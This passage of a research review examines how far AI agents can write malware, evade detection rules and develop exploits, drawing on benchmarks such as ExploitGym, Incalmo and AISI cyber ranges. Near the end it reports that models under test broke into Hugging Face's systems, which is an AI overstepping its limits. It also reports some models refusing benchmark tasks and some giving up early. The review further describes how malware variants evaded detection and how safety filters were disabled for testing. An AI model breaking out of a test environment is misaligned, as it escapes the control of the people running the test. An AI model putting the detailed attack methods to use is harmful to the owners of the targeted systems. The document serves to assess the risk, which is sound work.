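Hortea and Tapiador looked only at code. They excluded detection by behaviour and did not model how an attacker would get the program onto a victim's computer. Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork did examine behaviour. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), they used the programming agent Cursor to imitate an attacker with little programming skill. The agent wrote a script that compressed a test folder and sent it to a server on the same machine.

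The agent then wrote detection rules for the script, produced a new version that the rules did not match, and updated the rules to catch that version too. It repeated this until there were seven versions. The agent could check each attempt against the detector, and a single request started the last five rounds.

Every new version got past the rules that existed when the agent wrote it. But when the researchers ran the seven scripts and recorded the requests each one made to the operating system, the same three events appeared every time. The script started a compression program, that program read the folder, and a process opened a connection to the server.

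One signature caught everything in the first study, while the rules kept failing in the second. Much of the difference arose because Hortea and Tapiador selected their signature after seeing all the versions, while each Cork rule was tested against a version written specifically to get past it. The Cork rules were also narrow, and Roedig and colleagues acknowledge that a human analyst would probably have written more general ones.

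The researchers' evidence for detection by behaviour has a similar weakness. They gave Falco, a security tool that watches running programs, one rule for the test folder and another for the test server's address, but real defenders seldom know in advance which folder a thief will want. Falco also judges each event separately, so the researchers had to connect the two warnings themselves. Constant behaviour gives defenders something to look for, but they still have to distinguish it from legitimate activity, since an ordinary backup program also reads a folder, compresses it and sends it over a network.

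Roedig and colleagues conclude that inexpert attackers can now produce such variants. Their experiment makes this plausible because the agent did all the programming. But no inexperienced person took part, and the researchers' first request broke the theft into technical steps. The experiment also covered only seven versions of a very simple script.

### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

In both studies, the variation happened before anyone would have used the malware. In a more ambitious design, the running malware requests a new version of its own code from a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attempt at this, which Google found in June 2025 and named PROMPTFLUX. The program could send requests to Gemini, Google's language model, and one variant prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour.

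PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. In the samples Google describes in most detail, its author had disabled the function that would have replaced the program's code. Google rated the malware as experimental and found no sign that it could compromise a victim's device or network. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets linked to the malware. Depending on a company's model is a weakness, because the malware stops changing when the company cuts off its access.

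Rewriting can also break the malware. Hortea and Tapiador kept only versions that passed their tests, but Google mentions no comparable check in PROMPTFLUX. Suppose that 95% of rewrites work and that one broken rewrite ends the infection. After 24 hourly rewrites, only about 29% of copies would still be running (0.95^24), and more frequent rewriting would leave even fewer after the same time.

The summary of Google's report is more alarming than the details. It groups PROMPTFLUX with PROMPTSTEAL as malware that uses language models during execution, and says that attackers are deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. That is true of PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine. But PROMPTSTEAL uses a model to generate commands that collect documents and system information, and does not rewrite itself. That model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,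 is open-weight and from the same family as the best small model in Hortea and Tapiador's test, with about twenty times as many parameters.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), still calls the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". It describes no victim compromised by malware that uses a model to rewrite itself. It says that a second program, HONESTCUE, requests code from Gemini to modify itself, in almost the same words Google had used for PROMPTFLUX. But its list of malware classifies HONESTCUE as generating other malicious code, and puts only PROMPTFLUX under self-modification.

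The malware that had reached real victims by then was simpler. Google found two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in intrusions against Ukrainian organisations, and linked them to Russia. Both contained large amounts of harmless filler code, probably written in advance by a language model, to obscure what the malware did. The filler was obvious. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places, and CANFAIL still contained comments identifying the blocks of code that were never used.

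## Whether agents need tools built by experts

Hortea and Tapiador's model wrote working malware inside a pipeline they had designed. An attacker who couldn't design one would need either a ready-made pipeline or a model that works well without one. Researchers have compared these two options on simulated company networks and on web security exercises.

The simplest set-up gives the agent a shell, a program that runs typed commands, on a computer with the tools that human security testers use. Anthropic's experiments use Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many of these tools. Experts wrote these tools too, so the experiments differ only in whether specialists also built something for the model, such as a scaffold that makes it plan before acting or a toolkit that handles the technical details.

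Ordinary tools already help a lot. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in PicoCTF, a capture-the-flag competition for high-school students. Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher passed it the challenges through a chat window, and much faster when it had direct access to Kali Linux. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the set-up changed during the competition as fewer problems remained unsolved. Small faults in the connection between model and computer also mattered. In a network-defence contest, Claude never logged in to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text, which filled Claude's context window.

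### A translation layer for network attacks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a software layer that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built to help models attack networks of many machines. The model specifies broad actions, and ordinary programs turn them into commands.

The model writes short Python functions that call five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search it for useful information, and send data out. For each task, a program written by specialists chooses and runs the commands. To move to another machine, for example, the program checks which known flaws the target has and searches a library for a matching exploit. The layer also keeps a database of findings from the attack, works out possible routes through the network and maintains control of captured machines. The model can query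 the database, so its prompt doesn't have to hold the output of every command.

Anthropic announced the first results in June 2025. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, according to Anthropic, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, no model completed an attack, and the only theft was a single file, taken by Claude Sonnet 3.5.

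A later version of the study used 40 networks and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with only a shell, even though the researchers had written the shell agent's instructions with a security expert. They counted a network as a success if the model captured at least one important machine or set of data in any of five trials. That standard is lenient, but Incalmo also led on a stricter one. The model succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks with Incalmo and on none with the shell. Even with Incalmo, however, it captured all the important machines and data on only nine networks, sometimes because it stopped after its first capture.

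To find out why the shell agents failed, Singer and colleagues wrote correct solutions for some of the networks and compared them with the agents' logs. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the agents' tasks were irrelevant to the attack. For example, the agents guessed passwords or attacked services that had no exploitable flaw. They also got the commands wrong in 6% to 41% of tasks. In one case, Sonnet 4 chose the right flaw, but the exploit it wrote didn't work.

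### What the layer supplied

Singer and colleagues then varied the model and parts of the layer on ten of the networks. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on nine of the ten with Incalmo, while larger models with a shell succeeded on two. This is the study's best evidence that expert-built tools can make up for a weaker model.

It is less clear whether the smaller models lacked technical knowledge, such as how to write an exploit, or something else. The researchers also replaced the five broad tasks with 19 simpler actions, such as reading a file or launching a particular exploit. None of ten models then succeeded on any network, even though they could launch the exploits without knowing how they worked. Much of the layer's value must therefore come from combining small steps correctly. This version isn't exactly comparable to a shell, because the models couldn't write their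 own commands.

Another variation replaced the specialists' programs with language models. Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three test networks when it planned the attack and carried out all five tasks, but succeeded on all three when it took over only the movement between machines and ordinary programs did the rest. The model could therefore do some of the jobs, but not all of them in one attack. The researchers allowed only ten interactions per task, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

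Expert tools without a language model weren't enough either. Caldera, an established program for simulating attacks, has a library of more than 1,000 actions and chooses among them by fixed strategies. It failed on the ten networks and often attacked the machine it was running on. The language model in Incalmo seems to help by judging which action is worth taking next. A better test of this would be a simple program that tries Incalmo's suggested routes in order, because it would have the same tools as the model.

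The test networks had no defenders, and the attacks used only known flaws. Anthropic also notes that the researchers built some of the first version's tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new tools. Some of Incalmo's advantage may therefore come from its builders' knowledge of the test.

### The same attack from a plain shell

Within months, a newer model could do some of this with standard tools. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit agency. In the real breach, attackers got in through a publicly known flaw in a web server and stole data from 48 databases.

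Sonnet 3.5 with a shell searched its own machine but never looked for the target network, and it stopped after concluding that the environment was too restricted. With Incalmo, the same model stole the data from all 48 databases. With only a shell and the standard tools, Sonnet 4.5 identified the type of web application, recalled the flaw and wrote a working exploit. It then found login keys on the web server and used them to copy data from at least two databases. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, January 2026), the model didn't need to look up the flaw or revise the exploit.

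In this case, the model got into the network because it already knew the flaw and how to exploit it, not through a specialist toolkit or trial and error. Anthropic interprets the comparison similarly. It thinks Sonnet 3.5 could plan an attack when the toolkit handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to recover when its first approach failed.

Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in only two of five trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. On five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested, the model made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's tests at Carnegie Mellon revealed "a critical gap" in largely autonomous attacks. The Equifax flaw was also easy for the model to recall, since people had been writing about it for years.

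Part of the expert work may have moved from the toolkit into the model. Anthropic worked on Sonnet 4.5's cybersecurity skills before releasing it, to help defenders. An attacker who uses such a model benefits from that work without building anything. Sonnet 4.5 also no longer shows the limits of plain models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports much stronger results from a successor on large simulated networks.

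### A coding agent on thirty web tasks

Researchers can test the same question more easily on websites, because they can run each task many times. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 web-based capture-the-flag tasks from a benchmark by the security company XBOW. XBOW had not published solutions, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers solved all 30 tasks by hand so they could check where each agent went wrong.

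The researchers built three agents. The simplest was a single model that could run shell commands and Python scripts. The second added a model that reviewed each proposed action and could block it and request a better one. The most complex also had a planner, which explored the site, guessed the flaw and wrote a plan for the other two models to follow. They ran each agent three times per task and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, which they ran once per task because of usage limits.

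| Agent | Model | Tasks solved at least once | Average solved per run | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and Python only | GPT-4.1 | 9 | not reported | $1.43 |
| Shell and Python only | GPT-5 | 19 | 15.0 | $0.90 |
| With reviewer | GPT-5 | 19 | 16.7 | $0.64 |
| With planner and reviewer | GPT-5 | 19 | 17.7 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 (one run) | 19 (one run) | $1.26 |

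The totals were identical, but the purpose-built agents had three attempts at each task and Claude Code had one. Claude Code solved slightly more tasks per run than the best purpose-built agent. It also used a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

The rows for GPT-5 are a cleaner comparison. The planner and the reviewer didn't help the agent solve more tasks in three runs, but they made it more consistent and about a third cheaper, although it took almost three times as long. Switching the simplest agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 had a much larger effect and more than doubled the number of tasks it solved.

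Other research also suggests that specialised scaffolds matter less as models improve. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compared ordinary coding agents on all 104 tasks in the XBOW set with published results for purpose-built systems. Switching to a newer model, GPT-5.5, without changing the scaffold narrowed the gap and put the ordinary agents ahead in some comparisons. *Cochise* (2026) reports that researchers in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) replaced complicated scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. It raises the possibility that specialised scaffolds are only a temporary remedy for weak models, though it also says they help enforce safety limits and make runs comparable.

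### Where both kinds of agent failed

Claude Code and the best purpose-built agent succeeded and failed on largely the same kinds of task. Bouchari and colleagues describe four areas of difficulty:

- Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets another visitor's browser to run a script. Neither agent had a browser in which to test this.
- Some injection attacks, in which the attacker slips commands into a website's input. When the site doesn't display the result, the agent has to extract information through a long series of requests, and it lost track.
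- Flaws in business logic, the rules a particular site follows, for example about who may place an order. The agents looked for standard technical faults instead.
- Race conditions, which arise only when two actions happen at nearly the same moment. The purpose-built agent could act only one step at a time, and Claude Code didn't work out that it needed simultaneous actions.

The planner named the right flaw in 23 of the 30 tasks, and the agent solved 19 of those. Of its eleven failures, seven came from not recognising the flaw and four from not carrying out the attack. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck. The case is stronger than their count suggests, because the planner recognised the flaw in all three cross-site scripting tasks. If the agent failed all three for lack of a browser, as the researchers' account implies, it failed only one task in which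 it knew the flaw and had the tools.

They also suggest that the shared failures reflect fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. That may be right for business logic, but an agent without a browser would fail at cross-site scripting however well it reasoned. A browser is an ordinary program rather than a specialist security tool.

### The right flaw and a failed attack

A later analysis, Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work*, reaches the opposite conclusion about what limits agents. Koyalwar, who works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, tested open and closed models on 60 websites with deliberate flaws and discarded six sites that were broken. The closed models were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and the open ones were Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each agent received a minimal instruction to attack the site, with no source code or hints.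 Koyalwar then read the logs to see what the agents had tried and why they stopped. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) covered Koyalwar's conference talk on the results in August 2026.

Koyalwar read 54 failed attempts by hand. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. Only one attempt failed because the agent didn't find the flaw. One agent named the flaw and the technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but got one character wrong in a web form. A third found the correct server name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

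In the successful runs, agents also relied on recognising the flaw. They usually guessed it from the site's appearance or behaviour, and the guess was usually right. They seldom surveyed a site systematically, which human testers learn to do.

These figures need some caution. The 54 failures come from Koyalwar's "admissible set", but his article doesn't explain which failures qualified or account for the seven that belong to neither group. He was the only reader, and his employer sells security products. He acknowledges that he can't yet tell whether an agent was incapable of finishing or just had a bad run. His two ways of measuring this gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

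The conflict with Bouchari and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. They judged a plan that the agent wrote before attacking, whereas Koyalwar checked whether the agent had attacked the right flaw at some point in the run. An agent that tries many common attacks will often hit on the right flaw, even if it had no reason to suspect it. The tasks also differed, and most of Koyalwar's models were newer. Models could plausibly get better at recognizing flaws before they get better at exploiting them, since they can learn recognition from text, while finishing an attack takes dozens of correct actions in a row.

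### Tools or absorbed expertise

One explanation for how an agent can attack a system without an expert's help is that tool use replaces understanding. Haiku 3.5's results with the Incalmo layer fit this view, because the layer chose and ran the exploits.

On the other view, the model absorbed the expertise in training, and tools only let the model apply it. Sonnet 4.5's attack from memory fits this view better, and so does the habit of guessing the flaw at once. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 with identical tools is weaker evidence, because newer models also write better code and stay on task for longer, which could explain the improvement without any added security knowledge.

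A direct test would keep the model, the tools and the checker the same and change only whether the model could have learned about the flaw in training. Researchers could invent a web framework with an unfamiliar kind of flaw and compare it with a well-known flaw that takes about as many steps to exploit. If tools can replace expert knowledge, the agent should do about equally well on both. If the agent depends on expertise it learned in training, it should do much worse on the invented framework and improve when it gets a manual.

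None of the experiments above made that comparison. The failures on business logic come closest, because an agent can't remember the rules of a site it has never seen, so it has to work out what the owner intended and then find a way to violate it. The agents had the same shell on these tasks as on the ones they solved, and trying again didn't help. This favours the second view, but there were only three such tasks.

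Koyalwar's failures suggest that the second view is incomplete too. The agent knew the right server name but sent 24 requests to the wrong one, which a human expert would not do. An agent can therefore have an expert's knowledge of flaws without an expert's reliability. Simple tools can supply some of that reliability. For example, a program that always encoded web forms correctly would have prevented the single-character error. Incalmo does the same kind of thing on a larger scale.

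The evidence suggests that recent models have usually learned about common flaws from their training text, and that expert-built tools mainly help them apply that knowledge without mistakes. The user may need little expertise, because the people who wrote the text or built the tools have already provided it. But a toolkit covers only the attacks its builders included, and a model relying on its training should be most effective against widely used software with well-documented flaws and least effective against a company's own unusual systems.

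## Turning software flaws into working exploits

The web and network agents mostly attacked well-documented kinds of flaws, and Incalmo came with a library of finished exploits. Writing a new exploit for a browser or an operating system is harder, and attackers have long depended on specialists to do it. If an agent can write one from a crash and a short instruction, the claim that agents can build hacking tools without expert knowledge holds in one of the areas where it matters most.

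### From a crash to control

Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program writes data outside the space it set aside. Suppose a faulty program lets an input overwrite four neighbouring bytes. A random input fills them with nonsense, which usually crashes the program. An attacker who wants more than a crash has to know what the program stores in those bytes, get it to store something useful there, and choose a value that keeps the program running but makes it do something it shouldn't.

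One such write is rarely enough for a working exploit. The benchmark paper *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes exploitation as a series of steps. The attacker starts with a small flaw, uses it to gain stronger abilities, such as reading or writing any part of the program's memory, and finally achieves a real effect, such as running their own code. Each step depends on how the program arranges its memory while it runs, which is hard to work out from the source code alone. Standard protections add more obstacles. For example, operating systems place code and data at random addresses so that an attacker can't predict where they are.

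According to Wang and colleagues, earlier programs for automating this work relied on strong assumptions, for instance that the flaw was of one particular type or that some protections were turned off.

ExploitBench, another 2026 benchmark, divides exploit development into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested on the benchmark could at least reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 got any further. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

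Exploit writing still suits an agent, because the agent can easily retry in private and a program can check the final result. A crash or full control of the target is obvious, but the agent has to devise its own tests for most of the steps in between.

### The ExploitGym test

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw that the software's developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

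For each task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to attack a separate copy of the program, which it can reset as often as it likes. That copy contains a randomly generated flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. If the agent submits the right flag, a second agent reads the log. The task counts as solved only if the second agent decides that the attack used the intended flaw.

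The researchers ran seven models in general-purpose programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model got one attempt of up to two hours per task, with no specialist tools for exploit writing and almost no internet access. In the main test, the standard protections were off. The model companies also switched off the filters that normally block such requests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of all tasks | Flags captured through any flaw | Solved again with protections on |
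|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 11 | 0 |

The ranking at the top is less certain than it looks. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but according to *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Anthropic also ran that model's tests, and only a Claude judge scored them. When the researchers compared this judge with human experts on 58 attacks, it wrongly accepted two of the 28 that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the results much.

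Mythos Preview solved 21% of both the browser tasks and the tasks on ordinary programs, and GPT-5.5 solved 15% and 14% respectively. These rates don't support *ExploitGym*'s claim that the browser tasks are substantially harder. There were just fewer of them to solve. Kernel tasks were harder for Mythos Preview, which solved 6%, while GPT-5.5 solved 11%. No other model solved more than one kernel task. Kernel tasks are probably harder partly because a kernel crash leaves very little information about what went wrong.

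### What an exploit cost

An average successful run with GPT-5.5 cost about $23, took 50 minutes and involved 257 calls to the model. Most runs failed, so dividing the cost of all 898 attempts by the number of solved tasks gives a fairer figure, about $260 per exploit. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives about $1,300.

When models wrote fuzzers and malware variants, most of the success came from the first draft. Success with exploits can't have come from the first draft alone, because every model needed more than a hundred calls on average for a successful exploit. Many of those calls must have gone on reading code rather than correcting mistakes, but the agent also needs feedback, because an exploit depends on details it can find out only by running the program.

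However, more feedback didn't make up for a weaker model, just as testing wasn't enough for the smallest models that tried to write malware. When the researchers gave two models six hours per task, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within half an hour and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well after two hours.

### Protections, refusals and giving up

The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which the researchers repeated each successful task with the standard protections on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved (5% of all the tasks), and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 (2%). These percentages are probably a little low, because the researchers didn't retry tasks that a model had failed the first time. Still, the protections stopped most of the exploits, including all those by the four weakest models.

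In one case, an automatic bug-finding tool had produced an input that crashed only a test version of the browser engine. In the released version, the same input just caused an ordinary error message. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying cause and used it to build a working exploit for the released version, although the original report was newer than the model's training data. It could not do so with the protections on.

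The failures had several causes:

- Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. This is how Opus 4.7 came to do worse than the older Opus 4.6.
- GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the companies' filters were off.
- The strongest models often ran out of time.
- Some tasks may be impossible. The researchers don't have a working exploit for every flaw, so nobody knows what the highest possible score is. All runs together, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 tasks.

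Unskilled users would normally get a model with the filters on. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent had run anything, and no attempt reached exploitation.

### Flaws that nobody handed over

In 69 cases, Mythos Preview captured the flag through a different flaw from the one in its instructions, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first one. More rarely, it decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another, in a few cases by fuzzing. The programs were old versions, so some of these may have been known flaws that the model remembered. Still, these cases suggest that an agent good at exploiting flaws can also find some.

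Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and which one is harder depends on the target. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports a test on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Agents exploited 63% of the flaws without help and 96% after a hint about where to look, so finding the flaw was the main difficulty. ExploitGym's agents knew the flaw from the start, but even the best one failed on more than 80% of the tasks. This is probably because a smart contract already controls money, so anyone who understands its error is close to being able to steal, while an error in a program's memory gives the attacker very little at first.

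*FrontierCyber*, a test designed by the security company Irregular, requires agents to find and exploit flaws in real phones, routers, databases and other software. The agent gets a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and a fixed starting position, but nobody has planted a flaw or tells it where to look. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden value that becomes readable only when it reaches the goal. Since nobody knows the solution beforehand, Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how thoroughly others have already examined the code.

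Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were not very good. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Solving 39% of Hard challenges is therefore less meaningful than it seems, and it is safer to compare the totals. That comparison is also fair because both models took the same version of the test. Irregular warns that scores from different dates aren't comparable, since a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. It does not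 appear to have published a FrontierCyber result for any later model by early October 2026.

Some challenges, for which Irregular doesn't give a separate figure, use old versions of software with known flaws, so the 86 solved challenges don't represent 86 new flaws. Irregular says Astra found and exploited several zero-days, and it describes three, which were in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date phone. For the browser, Irregular had switched off a protection that would normally contain the attack.

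### Remembered flaws

Newer models also score higher on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the original study. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported about 26% for GPT-5.5, nearly double the 13% it scored in the original study. A longer time limit could explain the difference, as could counting attacks that used an unintended flaw.

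Old flaws also pose a more basic problem because a newer model has had more opportunity to read about them. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this result may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead.

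OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws in the same engine, all made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The two tests' scores probably measure different things, so Astra's drop from 100% to 39% is not a reliable measure of how much memory helped. The first score takes the best of five attempts at each flaw. The second must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit, because 39% of 20 is not a whole number. The gap between the two models on the second test is more informative, because neither could have read about the flaws. Astra scored seven times as high as Sol, which is hard to explain by memory of those flaws.

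Models have also been trained on general material about how to write exploits, and neither test is designed to remove the effect of that knowledge. But at least one result goes beyond what was public. Seunghyun Lee, a browser security researcher who helped build ExploitBench, found that Mythos Preview had used an approach that he and another specialist had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying there was no public information on it.

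Mythos Preview had less human help than press reports suggested. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* says that it took full control in 21 of the 41 cases with "occasional human hints". According to Cheng and colleagues, the scaffold sent these messages automatically, and they contained no security knowledge, only instructions to keep going or to finish before the budget ran out. Without them, the model's average score fell only from 9.90 to 9.55 out of 16. Cost was a bigger obstacle, at about $300 per attempt, compared with $25 for GPT-5.5.

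### Does a solved task mean a possible attack?

Even if all these results are correct, they may not show how well agents would do in real attacks. In ExploitGym's main test, the protections were off, the flaw was already known and the researchers had prepared a working copy of the target. That preparation took skill, and for the browser tasks alone, they could use only 185 of the 403 candidates they collected. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows and phones. David Brumley, another of ExploitBench's creators, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that success against Chrome doesn't necessarily carry over to web applications.

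The new flaws Astra found in real products are the best evidence that it can work without being given a flaw or having read about it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports more success than Irregular, which saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's tests, Astra used previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser to break out of the protected area and run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control. The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI's own experts ran its tests and could have chosen different targets or given the model more time. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't check the details while the software's makers are still fixing the flaws.

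The agents in these tests did more than replay old exploits, but the tests don't show that anyone can now break into any system, because no defenders were looking for an intruder. A test environment can also fail to contain the agent. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026.

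None of the benchmarks measures the user's expertise. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Anthropic, the maker of Mythos Preview. It says that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by the morning. But Anthropic doesn't report how often such attempts failed, and engineers at an AI company know a great deal about software. Cheng and colleagues expect models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026, and exploit writing to need "dramatically less specialist expertise" as a result.

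Even a finished exploit may not work on the next target. *php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a flaw in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Attackers made many attempts to exploit the flaw in the days after it became public, but there was little sign of widespread success. Hacktron says this is because the exploit has to be adapted to each website, which takes skill from a person or a model.

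To test this, Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to one website it had set up. Claude Mythos 5.1 needed about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. The three open models failed. Even after more than 20 hours, GLM 5.3 had succeeded only on its own local copy, and the other two never completed the first step. Hacktron tested only one target, so the exact ranking means little. But open models are the ones an attacker can run without a company watching, and in this test they could not make up for an attacker's lack of skill, even when given a working exploit.

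## Multi-step attacks on simulated networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine. To steal a company's data or stop its machinery, the attacker still has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move from one machine to the next. Many of these steps are easier than writing an exploit, but each depends on the ones before it. Researchers use simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether agents can complete the whole sequence.

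The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests AI models. It has built two ranges and has published results from them since early 2026.

### A company network and an industrial one

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

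The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a 7-step attack. It has fewer steps than the first range but has been harder for models to complete.

In both ranges, experts built the machines, planted the flaws and arranged them into a route for the attacker. The agent starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test whether it could break in from outside. Nobody defends the network, and actions that would normally set off an alarm have no consequences.

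### What a larger budget buys

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and varied how much computation they could use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

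Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off by then. Progress followed the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Ten times as many tokens therefore added about six steps, and a doubling would add not quite two. If that trend continued, the model would need several hundred times as many tokens again to average all 32. A run with 100 million tokens cost about $85, so making up for a weaker model with more computation would cost more than $30,000 per attempt.

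According to the paper's abstract, this gain requires "no specific technical sophistication from the operator". That is true of raising the limit, which takes only money, but specialists had already connected the model to its tools and given it a network to attack.

Counting steps also overstates progress, because the later steps take longer. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but an expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack (43%). AISI's later reports put the whole attack at about 20 hours, so these estimates are rough. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

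Older models often gained little from a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. In tests by AISI and Irregular, models released in November 2025 kept improving for longer. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of about $10 per run. So the value of retrying depends on the model as well as the budget, as it did with exploits.

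On difficult tasks, there is also a point past which starting again is cheaper than continuing a run. AISI and Irregular looked at the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. It first fell as the token budget grew, then rose because the extra tokens went to runs that had already made a mistake they could not recover from.

### The first complete attacks

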